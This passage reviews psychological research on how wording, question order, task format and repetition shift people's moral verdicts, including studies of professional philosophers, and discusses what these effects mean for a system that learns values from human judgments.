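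The 109 articles also cover a narrow range of scenarios. McDonald and colleagues compared 243 effect sizes by type of scenario, and 116 of them came from the original disease problem. These averaged 0.55, significantly more than the 0.46 average for all other scenarios. But 91 of the other 127 came from variants that changed only a detail of the original, such as the number of lives or the type of catastrophe, and these averaged 0.53, about the same as the original.

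Only 36 effect sizes, or 15%, came from scenarios that were really different. McDonald and colleagues don't report an average for these 36, but it must be about 0.3 to bring the average of the 127 down to 0.46. This estimate assumes that every effect size counts equally, which is a simplification, and it doesn't correct for publication bias. The researchers found nearly as large an effect in cases without a risk to life as in cases with one (0.43 against 0.51), but only 25 effect sizes came from cases without such a risk. The evidence for framing effects is therefore strong for the disease problem and much weaker for other moral verdicts.

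### Saving five or killing one

Some scenarios outside the disease family are trolley cases. Petrinovich and O'Neill worded half of their participants' dilemmas in terms of saving people and the other half in terms of killing them, with identical outcomes. They reported that the wording strongly influenced the answers, with more people agreeing with acting when the text described it as saving.

The Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a more recent example, a preregistered experiment, meaning that its plan was fixed beforehand. Carl can make loud noises to divert a shark from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. After reading about both consequences, participants rate the claim that Carl should make the noises. For some participants, the claim ends by mentioning that this will save the swimmers, and for the others, that it will kill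 the fisherman.

This manipulation works differently from the disease problem, though psychologists often group the two together. Both versions of the disease problem describe the same 600 people, and readers can work out either description from the other. In the shark case, one version of the claim mentions the benefit to some people and the other mentions the harm to others. The outcomes are also certain, so prospect theory's curved value function can't explain the result. A simpler explanation is that people give more weight to whichever consequence they have just read about. The wording might also suggest that the agent intends the death, which many people would count as a moral difference.

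Such cases have no risky option, so McDonald and colleagues had to decide how to score them in their meta-analysis. They treated acting to save the larger number as equivalent to choosing the certain programme, because Petrinovich and O'Neill had found more agreement with acting in the "save" version. This scoring is reasonable, but it is part of the reason the two effects have the same direction. The effects themselves share only the fact that each has a usual direction. The "save" wording makes people more likely to approve of the act, whereas the "lives saved" description of the disease makes them more likely to choose the certain programme.

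### Wrong, forbidden or blameworthy

Researchers can also keep the case the same and change the moral term in the question. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested whether the choice of term matters, since laboratories use different terms and then compare their results. They gave 740 people in the United States 15 short stories, which included three trolley cases, lies, drunk driving, theft, public sex, disgusting eating habits, and "victimless" taboos such as incest between adults.

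Each participant rated their agreement with a statement that condemned the act, such as "turning the train was wrong". The scale ran from 1 to 9, where 5 was neutral and a high rating meant condemnation. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four adjectives ("wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy"), with or without "morally" in front, and the person used that wording for all 15 stories.

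The overall differences were small. Average ratings were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". People were slightly more lenient when the statement included "morally" (5.57) than when it didn't (5.76).

The differences also appeared in only some kinds of story. O'Hara and colleagues found no effect of wording for deceit, for drunk driving, or for the comparison of theft with public sex. For the victimless taboos, people gave lower ratings for "blameworthy" (5.60) than for the other adjectives (6.17 to 6.31). For disgusting eating, they gave ratings of about 4.0 for "wrong" and "inappropriate" and 3.4 for "forbidden" and "blameworthy", and adding "morally" lowered the average from 4.09 to 3.37. The means and standard errors imply a d of about 0.3 for each of these gaps. None of them moved the average across the midpoint, so people condemned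 incest and tolerated sloppy eating in every wording.

The same study also varied the order of the stories within each group. The average rating across the three trolley cases was 3.73 when the case with the sidetrack came first and 4.90 when it came last. Neither average is above the midpoint, but the difference of 1.17 points is over three times the largest overall difference between adjectives, with a d of nearly 0.6. The choice of adjective had no general effect on the trolley ratings, but it interacted with order in one respect. When the sidetrack case came first, ratings with the plain word "blameworthy" did not differ significantly between the three trolley cases.

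O'Hara and colleagues conclude that studies with different wordings are comparable. They also warn that their results may have been biased towards finding no effect, because participants judged such a varied set of stories and always saw the groups of stories in the same order. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, add that a small effect can still be theoretically important. They noticed that the wording effects appeared for incest and disgusting meals, which they thought had no clear legal consequences, and suspected that people judging the other stories were partly judging legality.

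In their own experiment, 660 people each judged three versions of a dilemma in which an agent could commit a smaller wrong to prevent a larger one. The act was legal in one version and illegal, with a four-year prison sentence, in another. The third version did not mention the law. Everyone answered six questions about each version, in random order and on a seven-point scale. Four were about whether the act was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable. The other two were about whether the agent should do it and whether it was the best action.

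The "should" and "best action" questions drew significantly harsher answers than the other four. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that these questions draw attention to the calculation of costs and benefits, and that people don't want to look callous. A simpler possibility is that some people think the act is optional, so they deny both that it is wrong and that the agent should do it. On a scale that counts disagreement with "should" as condemnation, they look harsher on the "should" question than on the "wrong" question, although their view has not changed.

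The legal status of the act mattered much more than the wording of the question. Average condemnation rose from 3.35 for the legal act to 4.37 for the illegal one, and the effect was nearly twice as large for "impermissible" as for the other terms. The law is a fact about the case, so its influence isn't itself a wording effect, but the difference between terms shows that they measure slightly different things. O'Hara and colleagues cite similar evidence from the psychologist Fiery Cushman, whose participants judged harmless acts as more wrong than blameworthy only when the agent had intended and expected harm.

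A value learner may therefore treat a shift in answers as noise when the new wording changed the question, or treat two answers as evidence of different values when the wording only changed where people placed their answers on the scale. "Allow" and "forbid" provide a cleaner test, because forbidding something means not allowing it. In a survey that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said that the United States should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said that it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues reran this question too, and the effect was among the ten that replicated consistently. People are reluctant to choose the harsher verb, so the error has a predictable direction. Language models can also be sensitive to yes/no phrasing.

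"Would you do it?" departs further from "is it wrong?", because it asks people to predict their own behavior. Someone may think that diverting the trolley is right but expect to freeze at the switch, or think that an act is wrong but expect to do it anyway for their own child. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal cite two papers, by Tassy and colleagues in 2013 and by Gold and colleagues in 2015, as evidence that judgment and willingness to act can differ. In their account of the second paper, more people thought that the agent should divert a trolley than thought that diverting it was permissible. That is odd, since anything a person should do is presumably permissible, and it conflicts with Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal's own finding that "should" draws harsher answers. The direction of the difference between question types is evidently not settled. Answers to "would you do it?" also depend on the respondent's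 fears and attachments as well as on moral value, so for a learner that uses this question, v stands for a mixture of the two.

### Rating, choosing and filling in a number

The largest shifts come from changing what people are asked to do with the options. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 719 people to test whether equivalent ways of asking produce the same moral ranking. An earlier version, the poster *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, gives the means from five studies.

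Four of those five contrast two kinds of killing. In one, the agent kills a person directly and with great violence, and saves 100 others. In the other, the agent kills a person indirectly, through some mechanism, and saves five. A judge should prefer the violent act if they care most about how many people are saved, and the indirect one if they care most about how the killing happens.

The first study on the poster had 305 participants. Some rated only the violent acts or only the indirect ones (separate evaluation), while others saw both acts of each pair on one page (joint evaluation). In separate evaluation, people rated the violent act at 0.13 on average and the indirect act at 1.32, with higher numbers meaning more right. In joint evaluation, they rated the violent act at 0.59 and the indirect act at 0.50.

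Landy and colleagues call this a reversal, and the change in the gap between the two acts is statistically significant. But in these figures the two acts end up almost equal, so the preference for the indirect killing mostly disappears. This is probably because 100 lives and five lives both seem like strong reasons when people see each number alone, and the difference is obvious only when they see both.

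Joint evaluation also changes verdicts on morally equivalent cases. In the main study of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference abstract, 1,313 people rated five pairs of such cases on a six-point scale. At first, the two ratings differed in 62% of pairs, though this includes one-point differences, which random error alone could produce. When participants judged the cases again, the overall inconsistency score fell by 38% for those who saw both cases of a pair on one screen and by 23% for those who saw them on separate screens. The first judgments therefore depended partly on people seeing the cases separately.

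Another experiment on the poster by Landy and colleagues replaced the usual choice with a matching task. In the choice version, people said which of the two acts was more morally right. In the matching version, the researchers left out one of the numbers of lives saved, and people filled in the number that would make the two acts equally right. If someone answers that killing one person violently to save 40 is as right as killing one person indirectly to save five, it follows that killing one person violently to save 100 is better than killing one indirectly to save five.

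When participants chose between the acts, they preferred the violent one in 60% of pairs. When they filled in a number instead (matching), their answers implied that preference in 92% of pairs (d = 1.26). The gap between matching and separate ratings of each act was larger, at 93% against 53% (d = 1.45). These experiments had fewer than 100 participants each, but another found the same result within subjects, using 134 undergraduates who came to the laboratory twice, about two weeks apart. They favoured the violent act in 86% of pairs when they matched and 53% when they chose (54%) or rated (52%) (d = 0.81).

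Matching probably has this effect because giving an answer in lives makes people think about the number of lives. It may also be because some people believe that no number could justify the violent killing. They have no honest answer to a matching question unless the researchers provide one, and if they wrote down a number anyway, the task would record their refusal to trade as a willingness to trade. Either way, matching pushes answers towards the option that saves more people.

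The pattern extends beyond killing to medical treatment. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked about pairs of treatments, one more effective and the other better for patients' quality of life. Across three studies with 500 people in total, participants gave effectiveness more priority when they matched the treatments than when they chose between them or rated them. They also gave it more priority when they saw the treatments together than when they saw them one after the other.

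These results are a problem for the likelihood σ(βv), in which the difference in moral value, v, depends only on the two acts, not on the task. From the separate ratings in the first study, a learner would infer that killing violently to save 100 is worse than killing indirectly to save five. From the matching answers, it would infer the opposite with great confidence. Changing β cannot reconcile the two inferences, because no positive β changes the sign of v.

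### Size and reliability

The table puts the manipulations' effects on a common scale. Where a study reported percentages, dividing the change in log-odds by 1.81 gives an approximate d. The studies used different designs, so only large differences between rows are informative.

| What changes | Approximate d | Support | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching instead of choosing or rating | 0.8 to 1.5 | One research group, small samples | Towards saving more people |
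| "Saved" or "die" in the disease problem | 1.2 in 1981, 0.55 in the pooled studies | Many groups and countries | Towards the certain option when the text mentions lives saved |
| Judging Switch after Push | 0.6 to 0.95 | Several groups | Towards disapproval |
| Seeing two killings together or apart | 0.45 | One research group, several studies | Towards saving more people when together |
| "Forbid" or "not allow" | 0.4 in 1941 | Replicated in 36 samples | Against the verb "forbid" |
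| Positive or negative frames outside the disease problem | Roughly 0.3, before correction | 36 varied effect sizes | Usually as in the disease problem |
| The moral adjective, or adding "morally" | 0.3 in two kinds of story, little or none elsewhere | One large study | Depends on the story |

The effects rank differently by size and by reliability. Matching produces the largest shifts, but other groups need to test them with larger samples. The framing effect in the disease problem is the most reliable, and it is substantial even in studies that report every result. Order effects in trolley cases rank next in both size and reliability. Klein and colleagues also replicated an order effect from outside that literature. In 1950, Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters to their country if they had first been asked whether communist countries should admit American ones. Their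 answers were more lenient when the question came second, so the tendency towards harsher second verdicts does not extend to every normative question.

Changing an adjective has the smallest effect. It affects how strongly people express a verdict more than which verdict they reach, so it would mislead a learner mainly about the size of v. Gain and loss frames outside the disease problem are harder to rank, because their average effect is uncertain and the effects vary so much between scenarios.

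The usual survey precautions don't follow this ranking. Freedman and colleagues counterbalanced their kidney survey, but they had every respondent choose between two patients. They could instead have asked how many years younger a heavy drinker would have to be to deserve the kidney as much as a rare drinker. Landy and colleagues' results suggest that such a question would have given age more weight. The 8,092 comparisons could not reveal this difference, and more comparisons of the same kind would only have reduced the learner's uncertainty about its weights.

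## Tests on professional philosophers and of careful reflection

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, who had little reason to think hard about trolleys or imaginary diseases. If their verdicts shifted because they were careless or inexperienced, a value learner's designers could easily fix the problem by collecting verdicts from trained judges or giving ordinary judges more time. Neither remedy will work if the verdicts of trained and attentive people shift just as much.

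In *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, the vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training contributes to it. The "expertise defence" is the argument that experiments on laypeople don't discredit the use of intuitions in philosophy, because irrelevant factors are much less likely to sway philosophers. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions* that this defence depends on two empirical claims, that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that they are better.

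### The first test and an objection to it

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and with people who had no advanced degree. Participants judged pairs of cases in varying order. Some pairs resembled Switch and Push. Others concerned moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more blameworthy than one who drives the same way and harms nobody. A third kind contrasted an act with an omission, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own. Order effects were of similar size in all three groups, and philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics were no less affected by order than the rest.

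The effects varied more in direction than in size. In the comments on a blog post about the study, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel mentions that the two scenarios about acts and omissions produced order effects in opposite directions.

Participants also judged a general principle, the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Philosophers often use it to explain why diverting the trolley may be acceptable when pushing the man is not. Of the philosophers who saw Switch before Push, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of a moral luck pair favoured the same conclusion as the trolley order, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics,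 they were 62% and 29%. The order did not affect endorsement among non-philosophers.

Schwitzgebel suspects that non-philosophers didn't see the connection between the principle and the cases, but some philosophers did and chose a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given. If so, designers of a value learner could not avoid order effects by asking experts for principles instead of verdicts.

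Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, finds it puzzling that order had any effect on philosophers. They know these cases from the literature and from their own teaching, so those with a settled opinion should report it whichever case comes first, even if the opinion came from a biased reaction years before. Rini suggests several explanations that leave the expertise defence intact. Some respondents may have skimmed the survey. Others may have had no opinion, and given one only because the questions offered no way to decline. (In PhilPapers, a survey of professional philosophers that allowed more answers, only 47.9% gave a plain verdict for or against diverting the trolley.) Others may have known that their opinion wavered, and would never have based a theory on it. On Rini's view, the order effects undermine the defence only if the people who shift believe that their opinions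 are stable.

Rini adds that only a minority of philosophers were affected, since the gap between 70% and 28% is 42 percentage points. But 42% is a minimum, because the gap measures net movement, in which changes in the unexpected direction cancel out changes in the expected one.

### The 2015 study

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for conditions under which the effects would shrink. They recruited through American university departments, excluding those they had contacted before. Their sample contained 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

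Half of the participants were instructed to reflect by considering arguments for and against their first reaction, and how they might respond to variants of the case or to other descriptions of it. They also had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before they could answer. Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for everyone else.

Each participant judged Switch and one other trolley case. The other case was either Push, in which the victim is a hiker with a heavy backpack, or Drop, in which the agent pulls a lever that drops the victim into the boxcar's path. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. The averages below combine philosophers and non-philosophers.

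| Case | Badness when judged first | Badness when judged second | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Ratings of Switch moved the most, from mildly good to just on the bad side of neutral. The effect was about as large as the one Lombrozo found in a sample of mostly undergraduates. Ratings of Push and Drop also shifted significantly, but both acts seemed *less* bad when they came second. In the smaller experiments, an act that sacrificed a human life had seemed either worse or about the same when it came second. About 700 people rated each of Push and Drop, enough to detect a small shift towards leniency. Second verdicts are therefore not always harsher, even in trolley cases, and the movement in both directions fits a wish for consistency better than a lingering aversion.

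Order also changed how often people treated the two cases as morally equivalent. Among people who saw Switch first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop did.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no significant difference between philosophers and non-philosophers in how much order changed the ratings of any case. With these sample sizes, they would very probably have detected a halving of the effect on Switch, but they could easily have missed a reduction of a fifth. The equivalence ratings are more consistent with a benefit from training. The published percentages imply that putting Switch second raised the share of equal ratings by roughly 14 percentage points among philosophers and 27 among non-philosophers, though this difference was not significant in their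 analysis (p = 0.08). "No less subject to order effects" is therefore a fair summary of the tests, but philosophers may have a modest advantage that the study was too small to confirm.

There is no such hint in the framing results. Participants read two stories modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease and the other about a nuclear meltdown. One story used the "saved" wording and the other used the "die" wording. On the first story they read, philosophers chose the risky option 79% of the time under "die" and 32% under "saved". The other academics chose it 83% and 43% of the time. The gap among philosophers was almost as wide as the one Tversky and Kahneman had found among students, even though the disease problem had been famous for three decades. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than college students.

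On the second story, answers moved towards those other people had given under the opposite frame, as if participants had carried the first frame over. This is further evidence against David Mandel's suggestion that the effect comes from reading "200" as "at least 200". The wording was the same when the story came second, so reading it that way should have had the same effect.

### Reflection, familiarity and claimed expertise

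Reflection changed people's verdicts but did not measurably reduce order and framing effects, even though the instructions told people to think about other ways of describing the case. The reflective group seem to have taken the instructions seriously, since they rated Push and Drop as somewhat worse than the control group did, and fewer of them gave both trolley cases the same rating (39%, compared with 54% of the control group). The test covers only a brief pause and a hint, and longer deliberation or discussion with colleagues might work better.

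Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants about their background, which bears on Rini's explanations. Among the philosophers, 77% said they were familiar with the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. For framing effects, the figures were 62%, 26% and 13%. None of these groups showed measurably smaller effects than other philosophers, and their order effects in the trolley cases tended to be larger. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%.

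These comparisons are less secure than the ones between philosophers and other academics. The figures for ethics professors come from 99 people, and a moderate reduction in the shifts could go undetected in subgroups of that size, though the direction of the trends makes a large one unlikely. Participants were also asked how stable their opinions were only after they had given their verdicts, and professionals may be reluctant to admit to wavering. Still, the results count against the idea that the shifts come only from philosophers who know their opinions are unsettled.

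Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised, and they still doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem, would treat Push and Switch as equivalent in one order and not in the other. In a preliminary look at published papers on the problem, they found no strong relationship between the order in which an author presents the cases and the view the author defends. Published conclusions may therefore be less affected by order than survey answers, but this is weak evidence because authors choose their own order and may have encountered the cases in a different order.

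The 2012 finding about principles did not replicate. In the later survey, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% did so after seeing Push or Drop first. The confidence interval excludes an effect as large as the original 16 points. However, the later survey also included framing problems, left out the cases about moral luck and omissions, and made half of the participants reflect. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original without having heard of earlier research of this kind, too few to settle the matter. The choice of cases did affect principles in one comparison. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed the doctrine after Push and 50% after Drop, although the doctrine treats pushing and dropping alike. It is still unclear whether experts' principles are more stable than their judgments about cases.

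### Biases that differ between experts and laypeople

If experts and laypeople erred in opposite directions, a learner might reduce the bias by combining their verdicts. Two studies suggested that they do. Tobia and colleagues varied whether the participant or somebody else was the agent in a dilemma. In a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a traveller comes upon soldiers who are about to execute twenty captives, and can save nineteen by shooting one. Among 40 undergraduates, 19% thought they would be morally obligated to shoot, while 53% thought a man called Jim would be. Among 62 philosophers, the difference was reversed, with 36% for themselves and 9% for Jim.

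The reversal also appeared in Switch. In a sample of 49 philosophers, 89% of those who imagined themselves at the switch found diverting the trolley permissible, compared with 64% of those who read about a man called John. In an earlier study of undergraduates, the figures were 65% and 90%, respectively.

Tobia, Chapman and Stich (2013), in *Cleanliness is Next to Morality, Even for Philosophers*, tested whether moral judgments are affected by the smell of disinfectant, which is plainly irrelevant to morality. They sprayed some surveys with a scented disinfectant and others with water, then gave them to 168 students at a bus stop and 117 people queuing to register for a philosophy conference. The surveys described acts such as scattering a pet's ashes in a children's sandbox. When someone else was the agent, the scent made students judge more harshly and philosophers less harshly.

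Neither study is strong. The first used very small groups, and the second gave out scented and unscented surveys at different times of day instead of randomly assigning them to individuals. Research on cleanliness and morality also has a poor record. A teaching page called *A replication failure* covers a related result, the "Lady Macbeth effect". In the original experiment, participants copied out a story about sabotaging a colleague and then rated how much they wanted cleaning products.

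Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann ran a broader test, which they describe on Daily Nous. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, always in the same order. One was their shark case, another resembled the disease problem, and a third varied whether the agent was the participant or somebody else. The other two adapted the decoy effect and mental accounting, which are biases from research on decision-making. In the decoy effect, an extra option that few people want makes a similar option more attractive. In mental accounting, people treat equal costs differently depending on how they group them.

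Across all five scenarios, presentation significantly affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger in laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not significant. The disease-type problem produced the largest effect and was the only scenario that had a clearly significant effect on philosophers by itself. Changing the agent had no significant effect on either group, and Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that this bias probably doesn't exist. If they are right, the opposite biases that Tobia and colleagues reported were probably chance results, and a learner could not rely on them to cancel each other out.

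The shark case is the study's best evidence for expertise. Mentioning the fisherman's death instead of the swimmers' rescue significantly changed laypeople's ratings but not philosophers'. This doesn't show that the groups differ, because an effect of the same true size can be significant in one sample and not in another. Someone replying to the post also says that the result would lose significance after correcting for multiple tests. Horvath and Wiegmann think that philosophers may have a real advantage here, but that nobody can predict without empirical testing which biases philosophers will resist. They cite research on irrelevant options as a further problem for the defence. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, which tested laypeople and expert moral philosophers, found that adding irrelevant options to a version of Push raised the ratings for pushing.

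### What a learner gains from better judges

Designers who hire philosophers should not expect them to remove a framing effect like that of the disease problem. Every study described here that tested this effect on philosophers found that it changed their answers, and in the largest study it changed them at least as much as it changed other academics' answers. Hiring philosophers may reduce order effects somewhat, or make answers depend less on which consequence the question mentions, but the evidence for either is thin. Philosophers may also make fewer random errors, which these experiments did not measure. A learner could then reach a confident conclusion from fewer verdicts, but if every question used the same frame, the conclusion would still be biased by that frame.

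Choosing experts also changes whose values the learner infers. In the scent study, whether a participant was a student or a philosopher accounted for about 36% of the variance in ratings, because the students judged the acts far more harshly. The interactions with scent and agent accounted for only 1 to 2% each. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's framing problems, philosophers were less inclined than other academics to gamble with lives under either description. If v stands for the public's settled view, replacing the public with philosophers introduces a new error and leaves the framing effect in place. If v stands for moral fact, philosophers might be closer to it when no bias affects their judgments. Tobia and colleagues accept this possibility but note that there is no generally accepted way to check it, since most methods of assessing moral claims themselves rely on moral intuitions.

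An easier option is to select verdicts instead of people. Rini recommends that surveys offer answers such as "not sure" or "no settled view" and ask how confident people are. She cites a 2010 study by the psychologist Jennifer Cole Wright, in which order was less likely to affect non-philosophers' verdicts when they were confident in them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results do not contradict Wright's, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked how stable people's views were on a whole topic, while Wright asked how confident people were in each verdict. But a learner that discarded hesitant answers would lose many of its close cases, where it most needs information.

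It would be better still to know which people resist a change of presentation. Most of these experiments can't show this, because they gave each version of a case to different people. Rini therefore proposes surveying the same philosophers at two different times and counting only changes in verdicts that they had confidently claimed as their considered view.

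## Studies that question the same people more than once

Most of the evidence on presentation effects comes from comparing different people. These comparisons show that a group's verdicts shift, but not which people would change their answers. Researchers who question the same people repeatedly can see how each person's answers change, including when the case stays the same.

### What a difference between groups hides

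When Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers the disease problem, 79% chose the risky programme under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. This gap of 47 percentage points between the groups is only a lower bound on how many people would change their answer with the wording, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If everyone who changed chose the risky programme only under "die", 47% would change. But the same results are possible if 68% change in that direction and 21% in the other, a total of 89%.

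The bound is weakest for null results. Among the Italian law students, 48% accepted pushing the man when Push came first and 46% when it came second. Order may have affected almost nobody, but these figures can't exclude the far-fetched possibility that 94% of the students would have answered differently in the other order.

These bounds treat each person's answer under a given presentation as fixed. If answers are partly random, the same gap could come from a few people who shift a lot or from many who shift a little. The table shows three invented populations in which approval of an act falls from 70% to 30% when the presentation changes, roughly the fall that Wiegmann and colleagues found for Switch.

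| Invented population | Answers that change when the same presentation is repeated | Answers that change when the presentation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's chance of approving falls from 70% to 30% | 42% | 58% |
| 40% of people always switch from approval to disapproval, and the rest never change | 0% | 40% |
| 55% always switch from approval to disapproval, 15% always switch the other way, and the rest never change | 0% | 70% |

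A between-subjects experiment would give the same result for all three. Researchers can tell them apart only by questioning the same people twice under one presentation and also once under each presentation.

Suppose a judge approves with probability p under one presentation and q under the other, and that random errors are independent. Two answers under the first presentation differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers under the second differ with probability 2q(1 − q). One answer under each presentation differs with probability

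p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the average of the two repeat rates, so it measures random error. The presentation causes the rest, (p − q)². Averaged over all judges, (p − q)² equals the square of the average shift plus the variance of the shifts. A between-subjects experiment can measure the average shift, which is 40 points in all three populations, but not the variance, which is zero in the first population and largest in the third.

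### The same people under different descriptions

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that studies comparing separate groups cannot by themselves accurately estimate the extent of moral framing effects, or show how far those effects count against the reliability of moral judgment. McDonald and colleagues' pooled effect of d = 0.50 comes from such comparisons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore tested four types of moral framing effect on the same participants. They conclude that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of "some" moral judgments. Framing therefore remains a problem within individuals, though not necessarily for every kind of moral judgment.

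They also write that all earlier work on moral framing had compared different people. This is true only if the disease problem doesn't count as moral, because Diederich, Wyszynski and Ritov (2018) had already tested it within subjects in *Moderators of framing effects in variations of the Asian Disease problem*. They varied the frame, the disease, the number of people affected, the probabilities and the time limit.

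In within-subjects experiments, people who recognise a case may remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent, which would hide the effect. The first version may also influence the second answer directly, as seems to have happened when Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants carried the frame of one story over to the next. Researchers usually try to prevent these problems by putting unrelated questions or a delay between the two versions.

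*The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* (Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, 2018) reports three experiments that tested these precautions. The experiments used risky choices and attribute framing, which describes a single quality positively or negatively, such as meat that is 75% lean or 25% fat. Framing effects appeared even without a disguise or delay, and the precautions brought no convincing benefit. The wish to look consistent evidently does not remove these effects, although it may reduce them.

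Having the same people do both tasks seems to have made little difference to the moral preference reversals that Landy and colleagues studied. The gap between filling in a number and choosing was 32 percentage points when different people did each task, and also 32 when the same people did both about two weeks apart.

A change in judgment between two versions of a scenario counts as a presentation effect only if both versions describe the same facts. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 people how many civilians a country should sacrifice to end a war sooner and save soldiers' lives. Each person judged 21 scenarios with different numbers, each under two descriptions. In one, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported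 the war or the soldiers had volunteered. The paper calls these descriptions frames, and 78% of people gave different judgments under the two. But consent is morally relevant, and 69% of people never changed a judgment in a way that favoured willing participants in the war over unwilling ones, so most of the changes were probably responses to the different facts.

In the same experiment, between 71% and 78% of participants were consistent under each description, meaning that their 21 answers never implied two contradictory rankings of the outcomes. Consistency under one description therefore doesn't guarantee that people would give the same answers if the outcomes were presented differently.

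### The same case with nothing altered

To measure how much presentation affects people's answers, researchers also need to know how often people change their answers when the presentation stays the same. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, 288 people, nearly all of them British, judged six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, an agent could sacrifice one person to save others, and participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the agent should do so. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, and only the agents' names changed.

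About half of the ratings (49%) changed, by an average of nearly two points. In 14% of cases, the second rating was on the opposite side of the midpoint from the first. These reversals were least common for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs (8%) and most common for a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one (20%). Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. If each person has a usual answer and their departures from it are independent, a reversal rate of 14% means that about 8% of answers are departures.

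Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong considered whether people had changed their minds for good reasons. When 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, most of the earlier changes had not lasted. The odds of a reversal were about five times higher for someone who had reversed on that dilemma before. This is what we would expect if people gave a stray second answer and then returned to their usual view. Only 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions came from participants who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind.

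The researchers list framing among the circumstances that might explain the instability, along with mood and the influence of other people. Their design makes framing an unlikely cause, because each person read nearly the same text in the same order every time. Any effect of wording or order would have shifted both answers alike. Repeating a question this way measures random error, but answers can be perfectly stable and still share a bias.

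Boerstler and colleagues repeated questions about kidney allocation more times. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people judged pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in each session, among 60 comparisons, with the patients' sides and the order of their attributes shuffled. People departed from their usual choice 12 to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs and 1% or less on the three easy pairs.

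Those percentages are not directly comparable with the 14% reversal rate for the dilemmas, because someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time will give different answers in about 24% of pairs of attempts. Close kidney choices were therefore probably less stable than answers to most of the dilemmas.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the departures. For one controversial pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They also departed more often when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority, as the Boltzmann-rational likelihood predicts. But individuals could be fairly consistent even when they disagreed with each other. On the same pair, 53% of all choices went to one patient and 47% to the other, yet individuals made their usual choice 86% of the time. That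 figure would have been about 60% if everyone had been choosing almost at random.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible comparisons, compared with 73% for models of different people. When the researchers simulated a judge who always followed one fixed rule, the models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of comparisons. More than half of the disagreement within a person could therefore come from fitting models to so few answers. The small gap between 80% and 73% may exaggerate how inconsistent people are with themselves.

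Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time on average. Models of a person's different sessions also agreed less as the time between the sessions grew. Independent random error would lower agreement equally over any interval, so some of the change must have been in how people decided. Some participants came to rely on fewer attributes, while others changed in less orderly ways.

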